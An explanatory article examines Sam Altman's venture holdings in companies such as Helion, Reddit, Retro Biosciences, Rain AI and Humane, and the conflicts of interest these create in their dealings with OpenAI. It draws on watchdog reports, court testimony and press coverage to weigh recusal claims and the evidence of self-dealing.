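# Sam Altman's outside investments and conflicts of interest at OpenAI

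## What The OpenAI Files alleged and what Altman owns

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. He has run it since 2019, apart from a few days in November 2023 when its board fired him and then took him back. The nonprofit that heads the OpenAI group reported $65,638 in pay for Altman and an estimated $48,036 in other compensation in its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024. He holds no direct equity in OpenAI. Forbes puts his fortune at $4 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). He made it through venture investments before and during his time at OpenAI. Some of the companies he invested in sell to OpenAI, buy from it or have discussed doing so.

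Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified in May 2026 that his stake in the company was worth nearly $30 billion, according to AP's *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026). That stake gives Brockman a strong reason to want profits, but it also means he loses money if OpenAI overpays a supplier. Altman has no OpenAI shares, so he would not share that loss. His reputation and job still depend on the company doing well, but his direct financial interests are almost entirely in the companies OpenAI does business with.

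### Terms

A conflict of interest exists when a person's private interest could sway how they carry out a duty to someone else. It can exist without any wrongdoing. For example, a judge whose brother is a party to a case has one even if he rules fairly. Self-dealing is the act of using a position of trust to make a deal that benefits oneself at the organisation's expense. Proving it requires evidence about the terms of the deal, which is much harder to get than evidence of a shareholding.

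A conflict of interest is potential when someone has a private interest that a future decision could affect, and it becomes actual when that decision comes up. An executive who owns part of a chip start-up has a potential conflict when he joins a new employer and an actual one when that employer starts choosing chips. The usual response is recusal, which means stepping out of the decision, but recusals vary in how much of the process they cover. Someone can decline to vote on a contract after introducing the two sides and picking the negotiators.

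A related-party transaction is a deal between an organisation and someone who helps control it, or a company in which that person has a stake. Such a deal may be fair. US tax forms define the category more narrowly than ordinary usage. In its 2024 return, OpenAI answered "no" when asked whether the nonprofit had done reportable business with an officer, a director or a company more than 35 per cent controlled by such insiders. That answer is compatible with every deal between OpenAI and Altman's companies, because the question excludes contracts made by the nonprofit's commercial subsidiaries and deals with companies in which insiders hold smaller stakes.

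### A business under a nonprofit's control

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. It told California's attorney general in a letter that its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work," benefits all of humanity (OpenAI, 2025). In 2019 it added a commercial arm that capped investors' returns at 100 times their money. In October 2025 that arm became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*, explain that a special class of stock, Class N, gives the Foundation almost complete power over who sits on the company's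 board, and sole authority over safety and security decisions. The Foundation also owns about 26 per cent of the company, which it could sell without losing that power. Aguilar and Bracy are campaigners against the way OpenAI restructured, but the attorneys general of California and Delaware also acknowledged concerns about conflicts of interest and the board's independence when they approved the change with oversight conditions, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy.

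Private interests are harder to judge at an organisation like OpenAI than at an ordinary company. When directors owe their duty to shareholders, an outsider can check a suspicious contract by asking whether the company could have bought the same thing for less. Price alone can't show whether a contract serves a mission. Suppose OpenAI agrees to buy electricity from a fusion company in which its chief executive has invested. He can defend the contract because the power is cheap, or because abundant energy would benefit humanity. He could make the second argument even if OpenAI overpaid. He could also make it for a company that hopes to slow ageing, and for many others in a portfolio like Altman's. An executive who sincerely believes in both the mission and his investments may be unable to tell which of them influenced his decision.

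Enforcement is also weaker than at an ordinary company, where shareholders can sue or sell their shares. OpenAI's mission is meant to benefit the public, and *An Open Letter*, from the campaign Not For Private Gain, points out that the public relies on two state attorneys general to protect its interests. A firm rule bars a charity's board members from taking a share of its earnings, but Fortune (2026) notes that the rules are less clear when the charity owns a business. If a director gains through a separate company that deals with that business, the gain is not, on its face, a share of the charity's earnings.

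### The watchdogs' report

On 18 June 2025, two US watchdog groups published *The OpenAI Files* (2025), a website about OpenAI's governance, leadership and culture. The groups were the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, and the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns on large technology firms. The Midas Project's director, Tyler Johnston, had been collecting public information about OpenAI for about a year, according to The Verge's *The ‘OpenAI Files’ will help you understand how Sam Altman’s company works* (2025). The Files ran to more than 50 pages and drew on over 200 sources, including corporate disclosures, legal complaints, open letters and press reports.

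Much of the material had already been reported, as Nolan (2025) observed in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*. A year earlier, for instance, the Wall Street Journal had covered the holdings in *The Opaque Investment Empire Making OpenAI’s Sam Altman Rich*, describing Altman as "on both sides of deals." The compilation is a useful guide to existing reporting, but it does not independently corroborate the newspaper claims it repeats. The two groups said they had taken no money or editorial direction from Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI, or from any of OpenAI's competitors. OpenAI declined to comment to The Verge and did not answer Fortune.

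Conflicts of interest were one of four subjects, along with the restructuring, Altman's integrity, and transparency and safety. Filonov summarizes the main findings in *The OpenAI Files*, a digest of the site. The groups argued that directors whom OpenAI counted as independent had investments in companies that gained from partnerships with it. They argued that Altman had played down his own interest by claiming to have none in OpenAI, while much of his fortune, which they put at $1.6 billion, was invested in OpenAI's partners, such as the longevity company Retro Biosciences and the software start-up Rewind AI. They also objected that OpenAI had announced no recusals from the decision to restructure. This last point is the weakest, since a company can arrange a recusal without announcing it.

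The account of Altman's portfolio was partly an estimate, and The Verge called it the groups' "best guess." The Verge picked out six companies: Retro, the fusion company Helion Energy, Reddit, the payments company Stripe, Rewind AI and the chip start-up Rain AI. Humane, a maker of AI devices that appears in later evidence, is not among them. All six had "overlapping business" with OpenAI, a phrase that covered partnerships, supply contracts and even possible acquisition talks. It is hard to tell from the list how serious any one case is, because a signed contract and an exploratory conversation are very different evidence of a conflict.

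The Tech Oversight Project's press release, *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), used stronger language. In it, Sacha Haworth, the group's executive director, alleged that Altman had "engaged in self-dealing." The same release referred only to "potential conflicts of interest" when discussing the board, and a list of holdings supports that wording better than Haworth's. Supporting her claim would require comparing what OpenAI paid with what it could have paid elsewhere.

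The groups asked for high standards in vetting leaders "for integrity and conflicts of interest". They also wanted OpenAI to keep its caps on investors' profits, put its mission first, and have stronger outside oversight. Filonov adds a new investigation of Altman's conduct to the list.

In July 2025 the Midas Project filed a complaint with the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority. Singh (2025) reported in *OpenAI Faces IRS Scrutiny Over Sam Altman’s Alleged Tax Law Violations* that the group raised the possibility that the restructuring would give Altman equity worth billions of dollars, and cited his interests in Reddit, Stripe and Rain AI. The headline overstates what happened, because the group had only asked for scrutiny, which anyone may do. US law keeps the agency's handling of such complaints confidential, so the lack of news about this one doesn't show whether the agency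 acted. Altman still held no direct equity in OpenAI in May 2026, seven months after the restructuring. In its return for 2024, which Altman signed in November 2025, OpenAI denied having made any "excess benefit transaction", the tax term for giving an insider more than the charity gets back. The denial is OpenAI's own statement and covers only that year.

### What the board of 2023 knew

Complaints about Altman's disclosures predate the watchdogs' report. When the nonprofit's board dismissed him in November 2023, it said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Directors were uneasy about how little they knew of his start-up holdings, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. Some who voted to remove him felt that, without proper disclosures, they could not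 tell how he might profit from OpenAI's deals.

It is uncertain how much this contributed to Altman's dismissal. In a letter to Altman, the House Oversight Committee (2026) quoted the same investigation and presented the directors' ignorance of his investments as the reason they had asked him to leave. Fortune (2024), however, reported that the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the firing for OpenAI, attributed it to a loss of trust and ruled out concerns about product safety, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors. WilmerHale also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal." But OpenAI published only a summary of the review, which did not explain what caused the loss of trust, so it neither confirms nor rules out the investments as a cause.

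Helen Toner, one of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman, said in a May 2024 interview covered by Fortune (2024) that the four gradually lost trust in him. He always had an innocent explanation, she said, but in the end they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us." Her clearest financial example was the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund that invests in young AI companies under OpenAI's name. Toner said Altman had not told the board he owned the fund, even as he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI.

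OpenAI said it had put the fund in Altman's name temporarily, for convenience, and that he had no financial interest in it. In 2024 it transferred control to Ian Hathaway, a partner at the fund. Even if Altman stood to make nothing from owning the fund, Toner's complaint would still hold, because a board cannot judge whether an interest is harmless if it doesn't know the interest exists.

### The court exhibit

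In May 2026 the public got something better than a best guess. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit business, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo showed the court a list of nine companies that had done business with OpenAI and in which Altman had invested, with values as of 31 December 2025. Reuters reported these entries:

| Company | Business | Altman's stake at the end of 2025 |
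|---|---|---|
| Helion Energy | Fusion power | $1.7 billion |
| Stripe | Financial software | $633 million |
| Retro Biosciences | Anti-ageing drugs | $258 million |
| Cerebras | Computer chips | $3.2 million |
| Reddit | Online discussion | Sold by that date |
| Lattice (legally Degree) | Staff-management software | No figure in the report |
| Humane | AI devices | No figure in the report |
| Software Applications | AI software | No figure in the report |
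| Formation Bio (formerly Trialspark) | AI-assisted drug development | No figure in the report |

Altman's three largest stakes are worth about $2.6 billion, two-thirds of it in Helion. These figures are estimates because none of the three companies is publicly traded. Helion has no revenue, and Reuters gives its private valuation as $5.4 billion. If the exhibit used that valuation, Altman owned a little under a third of the company.

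Four of the six companies that The Verge highlighted in 2025 are on the list. Rain AI and Rewind AI are not, but Altman may still have had money in them. The exhibit covered only companies that had done business with OpenAI, while the watchdogs had looked at a wider range.

Molo also questioned Altman about Cerebras, with which OpenAI has a $10 billion computing deal. Altman's conflict there is small despite the size of the contract. If the deal had tripled the value of Cerebras, his $3.2 million stake would have gained $6.4 million, less than a fifth of one per cent of his fortune. The seriousness of a conflict depends on how far a decision could move the value of the private holding and how much say the holder has in the decision, and only indirectly on the size of the contract. A one per cent rise in Stripe would bring Altman about as much as that tripling of Cerebras, though Stripe serves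 so many other companies that OpenAI's business alone may hardly affect its price. Helion, by contrast, has no sales, so the promise of one large customer could change what investors will pay for it, and a rise of only ten per cent would be worth $170 million to Altman.

The year-end exhibit also leaves out investments Altman no longer held, such as his Reddit shares. They were worth more than $600 million on the day Reddit went public in 2024. Reddit and OpenAI signed a content partnership in May of that year.

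## Rain AI, Humane, Retro Biosciences and Reddit

OpenAI signed a letter about buying Rain AI's chips, supplied technology to Humane, did unpaid research with Retro Biosciences and paid Reddit for data. A conflict of interest could lead OpenAI to pay too much as a buyer or charge too little as a supplier, so a deal in which it spends no money can still favour the other company.

### Rain AI

Rain AI was a San Francisco start-up that set out in 2017 to build chips modelled on the brain. Ordinary chips use a lot of time and power moving data between memory and processor, and Rain's patents described doing calculations closer to the memory. Altman led one of its first funding rounds in 2018 and put in more than $1 million. Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he used to run, also invested, according to Data Center Dynamics.

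In 2019, with Altman as chief executive, OpenAI signed a non-binding letter of intent to spend $51 million on Rain's chips once they were available. WIRED obtained a copy and revealed the letter in December 2023 (reproduced in IT-Branschen's *OpenAI agreed to buy $51 million AI chips from a startup*). OpenAI told WIRED, in a statement that AIPressRoom also carried, that it had agreed only "to engage in discussions regarding a written agreement" and had "not proceeded with next steps." OpenAI never bought any of the chips, and a person with knowledge of the letter later told The Information that any purchase depended on a successful pilot (Palazzolo, 2026, *OpenAI Acquired Patents from Altman-Backed AI Chip Startup Following Failed Acquisition*).

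The letter was still useful to Rain. In early 2022 the company announced a $25 million funding round at a valuation of $90 million before the new money. In its documents for investors, Rain cited Altman's own investment and OpenAI's letter as reasons to back it. The $51 million in the letter exceeded the $33 million Rain had raised in total by April 2022. A chip company with nothing to sell has trouble proving that anyone will want its product. A letter from a well-known AI lab helps with that, so it could raise the value of Altman's shares even if OpenAI never paid Rain.

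WIRED could not determine how OpenAI would have used the chips. Rain was designing its first ones for devices such as phones, drones and cars, while OpenAI trains and runs its models in data centres. That makes the letter look a little odd, but it doesn't prove favouritism. A chief executive with no stake in Rain might have signed it too, because computing is one of OpenAI's largest costs, Rain was promising enormous energy savings, and the letter was not binding. WIRED did not report who at OpenAI approved it, or whether the directors knew at the time that Altman was a shareholder.

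Rain's later history counts in Altman's favour. The company struggled to raise money in February 2025 and began looking for a buyer. It talked to OpenAI staff, including Richard Ho, then head of hardware. According to Palazzolo's sources, Ho told Rain's executives that he did not want its intellectual property, which ruled out an acquisition, but might want its people. Someone then told the executives to list every employee in a spreadsheet, rank them and describe their strengths and weaknesses. OpenAI hired none of them through these talks, and Rain laid off nearly everyone in June 2025.

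Technology companies often buy failing start-ups for their staff, which can return some money to investors. OpenAI could have rescued Altman's investment this way without attracting much notice, but it declined. Its refusal is good evidence that OpenAI does not automatically help companies in Altman's portfolio. It is weaker evidence about the 2019 letter, because writing a non-binding letter costs far less than buying a company and different people may have made the two decisions.

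A few months after the layoffs, OpenAI bought some of Rain's patents after all. Palazzolo could not learn the price and did not say who approved the purchase. OpenAI could have had ordinary reasons to change its mind. Patents are cheap when their owner has failed, and a company building hardware may want to stop someone else from buying them and suing. But the price matters because, if OpenAI paid more than another bidder would have, the extra money went to Rain's creditors and shareholders, and Altman was a shareholder. His share would depend on Rain's debts and on which investors had the right to be repaid first.

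### Humane

Humane, a San Francisco company founded by former Apple executives, made the Ai Pin, a voice assistant worn on clothing, with a small laser projector instead of a screen. Altman owned 14.93 per cent of the company, while its two founders had 13 per cent each, according to Roettgers, in *Sam Altman is Humane's biggest shareholder*. The figures came from a filing with the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator. The Verge's *Some new details about Humane and its Ai Pin* (2023) says Humane apparently filed with the regulator because it planned to sell its own mobile service for the pin.

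The pin ran partly on OpenAI's technology, which made Humane one of OpenAI's many business customers. If Humane paid the usual price, the conflict was slight, because strong sales of the pin would benefit both Altman and OpenAI, which would collect more fees as more people used it. The conflict would have been more serious if Humane had received a discount, early access to new models or priority when computing was scarce. The reporting on Humane by The Information and The Verge contains no such allegation.

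Altman did little to promote the pin. When the New York Times asked him about it before the launch in November 2023, he said that customers would decide and that "maybe it's a bridge too far." The Verge quoted the remark in *It sure seems like Humane investor Sam Altman doesn’t care much* (2023).

His plans for another device created a different conflict. In September 2023 The Information reported that Altman had been meeting secretly with Jony Ive, the former Apple designer, about an AI device. Later reports said the two had discussed funding with Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese investment company SoftBank. Humane had to write to its stakeholders to explain that it was not involved, according to Julia Black's profile of the company in The Information. Altman said the plans were at a "very nascent stage."

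Altman, Humane's largest shareholder, was therefore thinking about competing with it. That was mainly a problem for Humane, particularly if Altman had seen its confidential plans, though Black did not report that he had. The risk for OpenAI was that Altman might keep OpenAI out of hardware to protect his 15 per cent stake in Humane. Instead, OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to buy io, Ive's hardware start-up, in a deal worth about $6.5 billion.

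By then Humane had failed. According to GZERO Media's *Who wants to buy Humane?*, it had sold only about 10,000 pins by April 2024, against a target of 100,000 for the year. It started talking to possible buyers a week after the first bad reviews and hoped to sell for about $1 billion. In February 2025 HP agreed to pay $116 million for much of its technology and staff, and Humane stopped selling the pin. Altman's percentage of that sum would be about $17 million, but creditors and investors with priority are paid first, so he may have received much less. Humane used OpenAI's technology, but Altman's connection to OpenAI does not seem to have made this investment profitable.

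### Retro Biosciences

Altman had far more at stake in Retro Biosciences, a San Francisco company that hopes to add ten years to the normal human lifespan. He put $180 million into it and is its biggest investor. According to Fortune (2023), he told MIT Technology Review that he had put all his liquid net worth into Retro and Helion.

Around the beginning of 2024, Retro proposed working with OpenAI. The two companies built GPT-4b micro, an AI model for redesigning proteins. They started from a small version of GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's general models, and trained it further, mostly on protein sequences. Retro's scientists then used it to design new versions of two of the Yamanaka factors, a set of proteins that can turn an ordinary adult cell back into a stem cell. With the natural versions, typically fewer than one cell in a thousand converts, and the process can take three weeks or more.

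More than 30 per cent of the model's suggestions for the first protein, SOX2, and close to 50 per cent of those for the second, KLF4, worked better than the natural versions. Conventional searches usually succeed less than 10 per cent of the time. In laboratory dishes, the redesigned proteins produced stem cell markers at over 50 times the level of the natural versions, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research* (2025).

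OpenAI had announced the project in January 2025. It said then that no money had changed hands, that Altman was not directly involved and that it never makes decisions based on his other investments, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has created an AI model for longevity science* (2025). In its own later account, OpenAI disclosed that Altman is an investor in Retro and added that "OpenAI's research team formed the collaboration."

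These statements address whether Altman ordered the work, but not whether his investment influenced the researchers in a subtler way. Even without any instruction from him, researchers may look more favorably on a proposal from a company in which their chief executive has invested $180 million. Altman's recusal would not prevent this, because the staff would still know that he had invested in it.

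The absence of payment is also only partly reassuring. It means OpenAI did not overpay Retro, but OpenAI was the supplier, and Retro received a lot from it. Two of the model's three lead developers, John Hallman and Aaron Jaech, worked for OpenAI. OpenAI also adapted one of its own models to Retro's problem and did not make the result, GPT-4b micro, broadly available. Other companies that study the same proteins, including the well-funded Altos Labs, could not simply buy access to it as Humane had bought access to OpenAI's ordinary models. A company hiring a contractor for such work would expect to pay for the engineers and the computing, and perhaps extra to keep the tool from its competitors.

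MIT Technology Review pointed out that the association with OpenAI could help Retro hire staff and raise funds. Investors in a young biotechnology company often cannot judge its science themselves, so they look for signs that capable people take it seriously. Retro's chief executive, Joe Betts-Lacroix, did not answer when the magazine asked whether the company was raising money at the time.

OpenAI did get something in return. Jaech said that the project was "meant to show that we're serious about contributing to science," and Retro did the laboratory work needed to test the model's suggestions. In August 2025 OpenAI published an account of the methods and results, which other scientists can use. That could make the project a fair exchange, and worthwhile for an organisation whose mission is to benefit humanity. It would be easier to judge if OpenAI had said whether it considered other partners,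 or whether it would have built a private model for Altos on the same terms.

The court exhibit lists Altman's stake in Retro at $258 million, $78 million more than he is known to have invested. Only part of that difference, if any, can be due to OpenAI, because Retro has other research, the valuation is an estimate, and Altman may have invested more since 2023. But if the collaboration explained even a tenth of the difference, Altman would have gained nearly $8 million from work for which OpenAI charged nothing.

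### Reddit

The agreement with Reddit involved real payments, and Altman took part in the talks. He had known the company for years and was briefly its interim chief executive in 2014 (Fortune, 2024). When Reddit prepared to sell shares to the public in February 2024, its prospectus showed that he held 8.7 per cent of the company and was its third-largest shareholder (Robison, 2024, *Sam Altman is set to be one of the biggest winners*). Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, held 3.3 per cent.

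OpenAI and Reddit announced a partnership on 16 May 2024. OpenAI gained real-time access to Reddit posts through Reddit's data feed and could show Reddit content in ChatGPT. It also agreed to advertise on Reddit, and Reddit would build new features on OpenAI's models. In its announcement, OpenAI (2024) disclosed that Altman was a Reddit shareholder and said that the partnership "was led by OpenAI's COO and approved by its independent Board of Directors." Brad Lightcap was the chief operating officer (COO).

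Most readers would have concluded that Altman had stayed out of it. A few weeks later, OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor, told the Wall Street Journal that Altman had "consistently followed policies and been transparent about his investments."

In court in May 2026, Altman described a larger role for himself. Molo, Musk's lawyer, said Altman had an "obvious conflict" in spearheading the negotiations. According to Reuters, Altman replied that the board was to approve any final terms, said "I had other people in the room with me," and called this a "standard corporate recusal." According to GeekWire, he also testified that the agreement came out of mediation under threat of legal action, and that the board asked him to take part because he had the most context.

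The testimony and the announcement can both be true, since Lightcap may have led the talks while Altman sat in on them. But the announcement left out what an outsider would most have wanted to know, that Altman had helped negotiate for OpenAI with Reddit while holding a stake in it worth hundreds of millions of dollars. On the same day in court, according to Lopatto and Field's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, Altman testified that he was recused from related-party transactions and let the companies' boards decide what to do. That fits his account of the Reddit talks only if "recused" means that someone else makes the final decision, though many people would take it to mean that he was absent from the talks.

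Altman's presence mattered because he stood to gain if OpenAI paid Reddit more. By June 2024 he and entities he controlled owned 7.6 per cent of Reddit, according to the Journal's *The Opaque Investment Empire Making OpenAI's Sam Altman Rich*. His share of every extra $1 million in revenue that Reddit received from OpenAI would be about $76,000, before any effect on the share price, and he had no OpenAI shares that would lose value in return. The board's reason for wanting him there is believable, since someone who knows the other side well can help settle a dispute. But some of that knowledge probably came from the same long relationship that created his conflict of interest. The directors could reject a bad agreement, but they could not easily tell whether a negotiator with no stake in Reddit would have got a better one.

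Reddit's shares jumped after the announcement. The Journal reported a 10 per cent rise and calculated that it added $69 million to Altman's holding, bringing it to $754 million. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reported a 13 per cent rise, which it said would add $1.2 billion to Reddit's market value.

A share price can rise because a deal is good for both companies, so the increase doesn't show that OpenAI paid too much. In court the lawyers discussed a data deal worth $200 million, so even if OpenAI had received nothing in return, overpayment would explain only a sixth of the $1.2 billion increase. Most of the increase must have come from other expectations, perhaps that OpenAI would renew, that more AI companies would buy licences, or that ChatGPT would send readers to Reddit. Altman benefited from all of these, so he had a strong private interest in reaching some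 agreement, whether or not the price was fair.

Comparing OpenAI's price with Google's is a better test. Google agreed in February 2024 to pay Reddit a reported $60 million a year, according to Entrepreneur. Reuters reported that the OpenAI deal could bring Reddit $50 million to $60 million a year, and the $200 million mentioned in court would equal three to four years of payments at that rate. On these figures, OpenAI paid about as much as Google, and Altman had no say over Google's price.

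The comparison has limits, because the two companies may have bought different rights. Fortune (2024) reported that Huffman said such contracts can specify how long a summary of a Reddit post may appear in search results, or whether the buyer must show Reddit's branding. The threat of legal action also complicates the comparison, since part of OpenAI's payment may have settled a dispute about the past. OpenAI and Reddit did not disclose the financial terms when they announced the deal. Still, the evidence suggests that OpenAI paid a roughly normal price, and I know of nothing public that shows it got a bad deal.

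Altman has since sold his Reddit shares, so he no longer has a direct stake in what OpenAI pays Reddit when the contract comes up for renewal. Reuters did not report exactly when he sold or for how much, so his profit is unknown, as is the part of it that came from the OpenAI deal.

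## Helion, and proposals that OpenAI invest in Altman's companies

Helion Energy, based in Everett, Washington, is trying to generate electricity by nuclear fusion. It is Altman's largest known holding. Its dealings with OpenAI are harder to judge than Reddit's because Helion has yet to sell any electricity, while Reddit was selling existing content at a price outsiders can compare with what Google paid.

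### Altman's two roles

Altman has owned Helion shares since 2014, according to Business Today's summary of an April 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation by Berber Jin and Kate Clark. He recruited the company into Y Combinator and became Helion's chairman in 2015, which may be why some accounts date his involvement to that year. In 2021 he personally provided $375 million of a $500 million funding round, GeekWire reported. He was already running OpenAI by then, and he remained Helion's chairman until March 2026.

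OpenAI and Helion made their first agreement in 2024. Altman confirmed in court in May 2026 that it would let OpenAI buy energy from Helion if the fusion technology works, according to WIRED's *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids*. He testified that OpenAI had never bought or received power from Helion. He also acknowledged that he had spent "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing, and that he had done this while chairing Helion's board.

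Altman said he had consistently recused himself from OpenAI's dealings with Helion. When Musk's lawyer asked what that meant, Altman answered that he had stayed out of the choice to go ahead and the last sign-off on terms. He said he recused himself at both companies, but as with Reddit, he could still take part before the final decision.

While SoftBank was finalising a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, Altman also asked it to back Helion, the Journal reported. SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, handled the resulting deal himself, which surprised some of his staff. OpenAI spent nothing on the deal, but it could still have ended up with worse terms from SoftBank. An investor who wants a place in OpenAI's funding round has a reason to do its chief executive a favour, and the favour may lead him to bargain less hard. The Journal's account, as relayed by Business Today, does not claim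 that SoftBank got better terms from OpenAI in return, and SoftBank may have invested simply because it liked Helion.

### The $500 million proposal

The Journal reported that Altman had proposed that OpenAI provide roughly half of the $1 billion or so Helion hoped to raise. Helion was running low on cash and had fallen behind on its promises to demonstrate a breakthrough. The deal would have valued Helion at about $35 billion, more than six times its previous valuation.

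Altman was recused from the formal decision, but his advocacy made some employees uneasy. Those who reviewed the proposal doubted that Helion's technology would work. OpenAI had set up an internal Slack channel to discuss the investment, but some staff stayed out of it, "worried that what they said about the transaction might wind up in court," as the Journal put it. The House Oversight Committee (2026) quoted that line in its letter to Altman.

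Musk was suing OpenAI, and cautious people write less down when their employer is in court, so that worry doesn't mean the employees thought the proposal was improper. But recusal works only if the people left to decide hear honest objections, and employees who keep their doubts out of the official channel make that less likely. They also leave less evidence for anyone who later checks how OpenAI reached its decision.

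OpenAI turned down the investment, and it also declined to rescue Rain AI. Both decisions are evidence that Altman does not always get his way, and he had far more to gain from this investment than from Rain AI's rescue. Business Today's summary does not identify who rejected it or explain why. The directors may have blocked a conflicted deal, or the finance staff may have decided that OpenAI had better uses for $500 million. OpenAI was under pressure to focus at the time. In March 2026 its top product executive, Fidji Simo, told staff to concentrate on products for professional and business users.

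Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has also invested in Helion, as Mathur reported for Reuters. Even when Altman recuses himself from a decision about Helion, his most senior colleague still has a private interest in the company. Brockman's conflict is probably milder because he has a large stake in OpenAI.

### What Altman stood to gain

Altman's stake in Helion was worth about $1.65 billion at the end of 2025, according to court disclosures. Helion's most recent funding round before then, in January 2025, valued the company at $5.4 billion. Those figures imply a holding of about 31 per cent, which fits Altman's testimony that he owns roughly a third. The table applies that percentage to the valuation in the proposal and to the one Helion actually reached in June 2026.

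| Valuation of Helion | Value of Altman's stake | Gain since the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| $5.4 billion (January 2025 round) | $1.65 billion | None |
| $15.5 billion (June 2026 round) | $4.7 billion | $3.1 billion |
| $35 billion (proposal to OpenAI) | $10.7 billion | $9.0 billion |

These figures ignore dilution, which reduces existing shareholders' percentage stakes when a company issues new shares. Dilution would lower the two higher values by only about 3 per cent, because the new money was small compared with the valuations.

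With $500 million from OpenAI and a similar amount from others, the proposed deal would thus have added about $9 billion to the paper value of Altman's holding. That gain would have been more than twice Forbes's estimate of his entire fortune, and about 130 times the $69 million his Reddit shares gained after OpenAI's deal with Reddit.

The gain would have existed only on paper. A start-up's valuation is the price of its newest shares multiplied by its total number of shares, although investors buy only a few at that price. Altman could not have sold a third of Helion for $10.7 billion, and if fusion fails, his shares may be worth nothing. But the Journal reported that he has pledged start-up shares as collateral for a line of credit with JPMorgan, which he uses to make further investments. If the pledged shares include his Helion stake, a higher valuation could let him borrow more without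 selling any.

The June round also gives a rough test of whether $35 billion was a fair price. At that valuation, OpenAI's $500 million would have bought about 1.4 per cent of Helion. At the June price, that stake would have been worth about $220 million, so OpenAI would have lost more than half its money on paper within months.

A gap that large suggests that the deal OpenAI rejected would have been a bad one for it, and is the kind of evidence that the watchdogs' charge of self-dealing lacked in 2025. It doesn't prove that the proposed price was too high, because Helion would have had more cash if OpenAI had invested, and OpenAI's refusal may have put off other investors and lowered the price they would pay.

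The June price is also an imperfect benchmark, because two of the investors in the round, Thrive Capital and SoftBank, had reasons to stay on good terms with Altman. Thrive led the round, and Business Today describes it as "closely associated with Altman." The other investors included Lux Capital, Lightspeed Venture Partners, SoftBank's Vision Fund 2 and Bill Ford, the executive chair of Ford Motor. All were outside investors in the sense that they were risking their own or their clients' money.

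### The March 2026 agreement

Altman left Helion's board in March 2026, as Helion and OpenAI explored working together. He wrote on X that he would still have a financial interest in Helion and would stay out of the negotiations, but that "from a governance perspective, this will make things easier for both companies," according to Business Today (2026). He had left the board of Oklo, another nuclear start-up, a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is in talks to buy fusion energy from Helion*.

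A director owes a duty to the company on whose board he sits, so an executive who serves on the boards of both the buyer and the seller has to look after both sides of the same deal. Altman's resignation ended that conflict, but the larger financial conflict remained because he kept all his shares.

Reports differ on what the companies then agreed. Axios, citing one unnamed person, described terms still under discussion. OpenAI would get a guaranteed share of Helion's output, initially 12.5 per cent, and the talks centred on 5 gigawatts by 2030 and 50 gigawatts by 2035, according to The Star's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman exits Helion Energy's board as firms explore partnership* (2026). A few weeks later the Journal reported that OpenAI had obtained the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts by 2035, about as much as 25 Hoover Dams produce. The Journal's report is the better guide to the final terms because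 it describes a completed agreement. It is unclear whether that agreement included the 12.5 per cent guarantee or the 2030 target.

Altman testified that he knew of a second agreement in March 2026 but not its details, as one would expect if he had stayed out of the talks. Responding to the same testimony in May, a Helion spokesperson still referred to "a potential deal" with OpenAI, which suggests that the companies had not yet settled any actual purchase of electricity.

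The quantities are far more than Helion can deliver soon. Helion says each of its reactors will generate 50 megawatts, but it has yet to finish the first. Supplying OpenAI alone would take 100 reactors by 2030 and 1,000 by 2035. BusinessGhana's *Helion in talks with OpenAi* gives a much higher count, 800 reactors by 2030 and another 7,200 by 2035, because it assumes that OpenAI's share of Helion's output would remain at 12.5 per cent and the rest would go to other customers.

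### The case for and against

OpenAI had good reasons to want an agreement with Helion. It needs enormous amounts of electricity for its data centres, and a right to buy power, unlike a promise to buy it, would give OpenAI electricity before most other buyers if fusion succeeds, without obliging it to buy anything if fusion fails. If OpenAI paid nothing for that right, it would lose almost nothing if fusion failed. Other buyers made a similar judgement. In 2023 Microsoft agreed to buy electricity from Helion's first plant, and Nucor, a steel company, signed an agreement to develop a 500-megawatt plant. Nucor is the better comparison because Microsoft is a close partner of OpenAI. Nucor's agreement suggests that a company Altman doesn't run could take Helion seriously.

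The agreement is a weak sign of real demand. OpenAI gives up nothing by accepting a right to 50 gigawatts instead of five, because it does not have to buy either amount. To an investor, though, 50 gigawatts looks like a huge order from one of the world's best-known companies. Helion has cited the contract in talks with prospective investors, according to the Journal, much as Rain AI once used its letter from OpenAI. Altman owns about 31 per cent of Helion, so every $1 billion that the contract adds to its valuation is worth about $300 million to him on paper.

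Buying shares is much harder to justify. The shares would have let OpenAI profit if Helion succeeded, and Helion needs capital before it can supply anyone. But OpenAI obtained its right to buy power without investing, so it did not need to risk $500 million for that right.

The technology may also fail. Helion's machines use magnets to compress a very hot, electrically charged gas until some of it fuses. As the gas expands, it pushes back against the magnetic field, and the machine converts that push directly into electricity. Each pulse takes a lot of energy to start, so the design works only if the machine recovers most of that energy and fusion more than makes up for the rest.

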